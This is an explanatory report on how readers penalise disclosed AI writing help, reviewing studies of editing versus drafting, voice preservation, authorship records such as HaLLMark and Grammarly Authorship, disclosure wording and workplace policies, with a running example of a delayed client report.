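Another part of Article 50 could make undisclosed AI use easier to detect. It requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text in a form that software can read, except for standard editing such as correcting grammar. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the marks survive copying and pasting, a recipient could check a letter for them, and staying silent would be riskier for people who send AI-generated text unchanged. Rewording the text might still remove the marks, and the law requires them to be robust only as far as technically feasible.

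## Design choices that could reduce the penalty

Readers rate writing lower when the writer discloses AI help, and writers who don't disclose it risk being found out. Writers would therefore benefit from a kind of AI help that readers mind less, or a better way of disclosing it. Researchers have proposed many such designs but have tested most of them only on writers, who may like a tool even when their readers dislike the results.

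### Editing instead of drafting

The simplest proposal is to let the AI edit a text but not draft it. If readers object to low effort or lost authenticity, they should mind editing less, because the writer has already decided what to say and put it into words.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which American crowd workers wrote 407 short essays and stories. Some worked alone, some wrote a draft and had ChatGPT polish it, and others had ChatGPT write the draft and then asked it for changes. Another 786 people each rated six of the texts from 1 to 5 stars. About half the raters, chosen at random, learned how the writer had used ChatGPT.

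Readers rated essays and stories lower when they learned that ChatGPT had written the draft. When they learned that it had only edited the draft, they rated the stories lower, but there was no clear drop for the essays. This fits the results for JT's work email, where trust fell little when AI refined JT's own thoughts.

The penalties were modest and depended on the reader. People confident in their own writing took 0.32 stars off essays that ChatGPT had drafted and 0.18 off stories it had edited. Less confident people took 0.23 stars off the drafted essays and otherwise showed no clear reaction. The penalty for edited stories came mainly from people who knew ChatGPT well. They may have known how much "polishing" can change a story, though the experiment didn't test this.

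Giving up AI drafts could also hurt a writer's ratings more than it helps them. The texts that ChatGPT drafted got higher ratings than the unaided ones, and Li, Liang and colleagues note that this may have remained true even after disclosure. But the writers chose how to work, so the comparison is unreliable, and the model was GPT-3.5.

A stricter limit is to have the AI comment on a draft and leave all the wording to the writer. Even Oxide's rule for blog posts allows this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their drafts after feedback from one of four versions of an AI, some designed to flatter. Quality rose by an average of 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale, with no clear difference between the versions. Since everyone got AI feedback, part of the gain may come from writing a second draft.

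Feedback also seems to leave writers feeling responsible for their work. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) surveyed 51 academic peer reviewers and found no evidence that AI comments reduced their sense of ownership or accountability. The reviewers weren't very impressed with the comments, however, and 14 agreed that some were inappropriate.

Neither study tested readers. They probably mind AI feedback no more than AI editing, since every word is still the writer's when AI only gives feedback. But a reader who hears only that "AI helped" can't tell that the help was limited to feedback.

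### Getting the content from the writer

In another approach, the AI supplies the wording but tries to get the ideas from the writer. This should help most with readers who doubt that a text expresses what the writer thinks.

*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this by asking 550 Americans to reply to two posts from a vaccine-sceptical forum. One group wrote alone. A guided group could request AI help through four buttons, including "Give me a hint" and "Make it substantial". An unguided group typed whatever requests they liked into a chat window. The last group had to write a full draft before the AI would help rewrite it. Everyone then rated their own replies from 1 to 7.

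| Kind of help | Effective | In my own tone | My own thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Guided co-writing | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Unguided co-writing | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Rewriting a finished draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

Compared with people who wrote unaided, those who had any kind of AI help thought their replies were more effective but less in their own tone. Only the unguided group clearly felt that their replies reflected their own thoughts less.

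The difference between the guided and unguided groups could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that guidance protects a writer's thoughts. About half of the guided sessions also began with a request for a hint, which supplied facts or arguments rather than drawing ideas out of the writer. Some people may therefore have rated a reply as their own thinking when its main point had come from the model a minute earlier.

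Rewriting is a better test because those writers had to think of something to say first. They mostly kept their original kind of argument, and their final replies were longer and contained more factual claims.

No readers judged the replies, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. Li, Bae and colleagues acknowledge that writers and audiences often disagree about how effective a message is. AI help also didn't make people more willing to post their replies.

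### One email through two designs

Suppose Dana, the client waiting for Maya's report, writes, "Is the report still coming on Friday? I present the findings to our board on the 12th, so let me know if anything will be missing."

Maya could use a system called ResQ, which turns an incoming email into questions. It might list three: whether the report will be ready on Friday, when Dana will get it, and what she can use at the board meeting. Maya picks "no" for the first and types "the 14th" for the second. The third makes her notice that the 14th is too late for the board, so she types "regions with complete data, by the 11th". The AI then writes:

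"I am sorry, but the report will not be ready on Friday. You will receive it on the 14th. For your board meeting, I can send the results from the regions with complete data by the 11th."

Maya made every promise in this email but wrote almost none of it. The email doesn't explain the delay, because Dana didn't ask for a reason. Maya could add a reason in a box for further instructions if she thought of it.

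*Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) presents the other design, which is meant for phones. Maya taps a sentence in Dana's email and types her response to it. Under the first sentence she writes, "No, sorry, the survey data came in late. You'll have it on the 14th." Under the second she writes, "I can send the regions with complete data by the 11th, the rest will be missing." She can send this as it is or ask the AI to improve the whole message and highlight its changes. Here it might only insert "but" before "the rest".

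Both emails are better than one generated from the request "write to Dana that the report is late", because both deal with the board meeting. That would help Dana whether or not she knew about the AI. If she found out, Maya could say that AI had corrected one sentence in the second email, and the evidence on editing suggests this would do little harm. For the ResQ email, Maya could say only that she had made the decisions.

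*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) tested ResQ, which drafts replies from the user's answers to AI-generated questions. Twelve people in Japan answered formal emails with ResQ, with an ordinary AI prompt or without AI. They worked faster with ResQ and found it less tiring. Eighteen outside raters scored the ResQ replies well above the unaided ones for politeness, readability and meeting the sender's requests (d = 1.21), but not clearly above the replies written with a prompt. Writers felt less like the author of their replies with ResQ than with either alternative. The experiment didn't test how readers react when told about the AI help, so it doesn't show whether they would object less to this kind.

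### Keeping the writer's voice

Many readers complain that AI text sounds mechanical, and some recognise it by its familiar phrasing. A model that wrote more like its user could address both problems.

The obvious way to reduce the penalty is to show the model samples of the user's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given such samples could partly imitate a person's style in news and email, but struggled with informal writing in blogs and forums. Imitation is more useful to most people in email, but a stiff tone stands out most in informal writing.

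Writers can instead edit the AI's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people supplied the content, got a draft from a model and revised it. Their edits moved the text towards their own style, but it was still much closer to AI writing on a computer measure of style. The writers thought the result was authentic anyway. Maya may therefore be a poor judge of whether an email sounds like her, and a friend who knows her emails would be a better one.

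Findings conflict on how personalisation affects writers. Professional writers interviewed for *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) suggested that a model trained on samples of their own writing would help them keep an authentic voice. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) concludes that personalised AI undermines writers' autonomy and sense of ownership. Both could be right, since AI can imitate a writer's voice in a text the writer did little to produce.

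There is less evidence on readers. Many of the avid readers in *It was 80% me, 20% AI* could tell a writer's independent work from their AI-assisted work, yet they were interested in reading co-written texts. But people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually curious about AI. Röttger and colleagues' reranking method made writers of political opinions seem less exaggerated, but the readers didn't know AI was involved. So it is unclear whether a more personal style reduces the disclosure penalty or just makes AI harder to recognise.

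### Better text and better disguise

Some designs give readers something they want, while others only keep them from noticing the AI. A useful test is whether the design would still be worth using if the reader knew how the text was written. Whether or not Dana knows, she benefits from the question about the board meeting and from a style that keeps Maya's "I think" where Maya is unsure. She gains nothing from a tool that swaps words or adds typos to fool a detector.

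Disguise can help an individual writer, at least for a while. But it makes discovery worse, because the reader learns that the writer used AI and also took trouble to hide it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a mathematical model of online content, represents this with two discounts:

value if the creator discloses = f × v

value if the platform flags undisclosed use = k × f × v

Here v is the quality of the content, and f and k are numbers between 0 and 1. If v is 10, f is 0.8 and k is 0.7, the content is worth 8 to a viewer if the creator discloses using AI and 5.6 if the platform catches them instead. This extra loss is an assumption of the model, but it fits experiments in which exposure damaged trust more than disclosure did.

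Disguising AI text as human writing also hurts people who don't do it. Dibia points out that Amazon buyers can become suspicious of any book when they have no way to verify who wrote it. If tools learn to imitate typos and short, blunt sentences, those features will no longer reassure readers that a person wrote the text, and honest writers will need another way to show that they did.

Some companies may end up selling both tools that disguise AI-written text and tools that prove human authorship. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) accuses the writing-software company in its title, and also tries out the company's tool for showing that a person wrote a text.

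### Records of who wrote what

A process record shows how a text was written. AI detectors look only at the finished text, so they can't tell a human draft that AI polished from an AI draft that a person polished, as *Humanly* (2026) explains. Humanly itself is a writing program in which an instructor or other task owner sets the rules on AI use and can then inspect the writing process.

The best-documented system of this kind is HaLLMark, which Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) describe in *The HaLLMark Effect*. It combines a text editor with GPT-4 and works roughly like this:

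1. The system stores each prompt and the model's answer.
2. It colours text orange if it came directly from the model.
3. The writer marks passages in green if the model influenced them.
4. A timeline shows when the person wrote and when they used the AI, along with the percentage of text from each.

Thirteen creative writers wrote for 20 minutes with HaLLMark and 20 minutes with a version without the record. On average, the model wrote 13.7% of their text without the record and 3.5% with it, although they prompted it about as often. Seeing the colours apparently made them rewrite or leave out more of the AI's sentences.

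The writers also expected HaLLMark to be much better than the plain version for explaining their AI use to others, rating the two 6.3 and 3.1 out of 7. But one worried that readers would "nitpick" a completely transparent text, and another didn't want readers to reduce the work to a single number. Hoque and colleagues didn't test how readers would react.

Nakano and colleagues' experiment gives these writers some reason to worry. Its highlighted sentences and percentages resembled HaLLMark's, and readers thought less of authors as the AI share rose. One participant doubted an apology's sincerity after seeing that AI had written or edited only 10% of it. Another, who saw the same share in a guide to industrial equipment, assumed that AI had filled a few gaps and didn't change their rating.

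The experiment didn't compare this detailed record with a plain statement that the author had used AI. A record showing 10% AI use might still be better for a writer than a vague note that leads readers to assume 90%.

Percentages can also mislead. HaLLMark stops counting a sentence as the AI's once the writer has reworded it, so a story could score close to 0% AI even if the plot came from the model. *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025), a mathematics paper, proposes a simpler format with no total score, marking AI paragraphs with an orange bar and human writing with a blue one. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) proposes showing what the writer did with the AI's text. It compares the writer to a poet who makes a poem by blacking out most of a printed page. This could appeal to readers of fiction, but it would be out of place on business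 documents such as invoices.

Commercial records are designed more to prove that a person did the writing. Grammarly offers one called Authorship, which sorts text into categories such as typed, pasted, AI-generated and AI-modified. It also counts writing sessions and can replay the writing process. For one article on Plagiarism Today, it showed that the author had typed 92% of the text directly and spent an hour and 40 minutes on it. It labeled the opening sentence "unknown" because he had pasted it from another editor.

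Such errors are harmless unless someone treats the record as proof of whether the writer used AI. Mills, in *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, found that the tool labelled dictated text as copied, which would be unfair to people who can't type easily. A cheat could also read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it in, and the record would correctly show that a person typed every word, even though the chatbot wrote them.

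A replay can seriously compromise the writer's privacy because it shows what they deleted. If Maya first blamed a colleague for the delay and then removed the accusation, Dana could still see it. Evidence on how people feel about being monitored comes mostly from students. According to *I never knew what Provena did* (2026), earlier research on a programming course that logged keystrokes found that most students viewed the logging positively. A few found it invasive, and its main harm was anxiety. The students might have felt differently about an employer who kept the logs for years.

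Records are therefore most useful to someone who writes unaided and fears a false accusation, especially if she can keep the record private until she needs it. For someone who did use AI, publishing a record may mostly draw attention to that use. A writer also has to turn recording on before starting, since most tools don't keep such a history by default. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a program in which writers must explicitly accept each AI suggestion, but the accepted text then looks the same as everything else.

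### Wording the disclosure

Many readers assume the worst when they see "AI-generated", so a more precise statement of how AI was used might reduce the penalty without any change to the text. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes that writers report separately what happened to the wording, how they produced the text and how someone reviewed it. Maya could write, "I drafted this summary, AI shortened it, and I checked the figures against the survey."

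The best evidence for precise disclosure is the experiment on news headlines, in which the penalty nearly disappeared once readers knew that a journalist had been in charge. But describing the AI differently did little for fiction, and none of the wordings that Schilke and Reimann tested for workplace disclosures prevented a loss of trust.

A more detailed notice about AI can also backfire. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short news articles with no notice about AI, then articles with either a one-line notice or a detailed one. The analysis covered 34 people, who rated their trust out of 15 and said whether they would subscribe.

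| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that short notices are safer, which is plausible, but the detailed notices also reported more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", whereas the detailed one listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to those extra tasks rather than to the length. With fewer than 20 people per type of notice, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest penalty for the short notice.

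Although the detailed notices did worse, 22 of the 34 participants preferred them. Most of those who preferred a one-line notice wanted a way to get more information. One specific sentence with a link to the details would suit both groups, and would probably work for a long report as well as a news article.

The stated reason for using AI may matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to cut costs. They still trusted the publisher less than when it used photographs.

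The reason a sender gave for using AI also mattered in Atlassian's test of a work email. When the sender said AI had helped the team and client, rather than saved time, recommendations for the sender rose eight points, and the share of readers who credited the sender with effort rose from 45% to 56%. Atlassian did this research itself and sells software to the employers it is advising. If about 200 people saw each wording, the rise in recommendations would have a margin of error of nearly ten points.

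Even if the rise is real, readers can't tell from the phrase what the AI did. Anyone can claim to have used AI for the team, and colleagues who see the claim often will probably stop believing it. It is harder to falsely claim "I checked every figure", because one wrong figure disproves it.

### Changing the norm

If readers object to AI use because it breaks a norm, a shared policy could reduce the penalty more than any individual's wording. There is some evidence for this in teams that celebrate AI, where the laziness penalty nearly disappears, though those teams may have attracted people who already liked AI.

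Common use of AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the penalty. In Atlassian's separate survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers, 94% had used AI at work in the past month and nearly 80% were open about it with managers and peers. Yet the email's sender still faced a large penalty for disclosing AI use. Workers may also need to see that their managers approve of AI for the particular task.

Making disclosure compulsory isn't enough either, since Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust whether or not it was voluntary. Machine learning conferences may be an exception because authors there routinely report AI editing. In Leysen and colleagues' experiment, such statements did no clear harm, but the reviewers were AI models, whose ratings may not reflect how human reviewers feel about effort.

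A useful policy would specify which AI help writers must disclose, which they needn't mention, and which texts they should write themselves. When Hoque and colleagues reviewed the policies of publishers, universities and other bodies in 2023, they found broad agreement that authors should report AI-generated content and take responsibility for it. The policies were much vaguer about what to report. The Authors Guild, for example, limited AI-generated text to 5% without explaining how to measure it.

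A workplace could let staff polish routine emails with AI without disclosing it, require a person to check every figure in a report, and ask managers to write their own feedback on colleagues. A forum whose readers hate AI prose could reasonably choose a stricter rule, as Oxide did for its blog. Either policy tells readers what to expect, but a strict rule works only if people follow it, and it gives anyone who breaks it a reason to disguise their AI text.

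To test whether a company policy allowing AI for editing reduces the penalty, researchers could show people the same AI-assisted email and tell a random half that the sender's company has such a policy. In a larger experiment, they could introduce the policy in some teams before others and compare how colleagues rate one another.

A company's policy doesn't bind its clients, so Maya would still need to agree with Dana on how she uses AI. She could tell Dana at the start of the project that she uses AI to tidy her emails but writes and checks all the findings herself. Dana could then object before any work depended on it, and she wouldn't have to wonder whether Maya had used AI in earlier emails.
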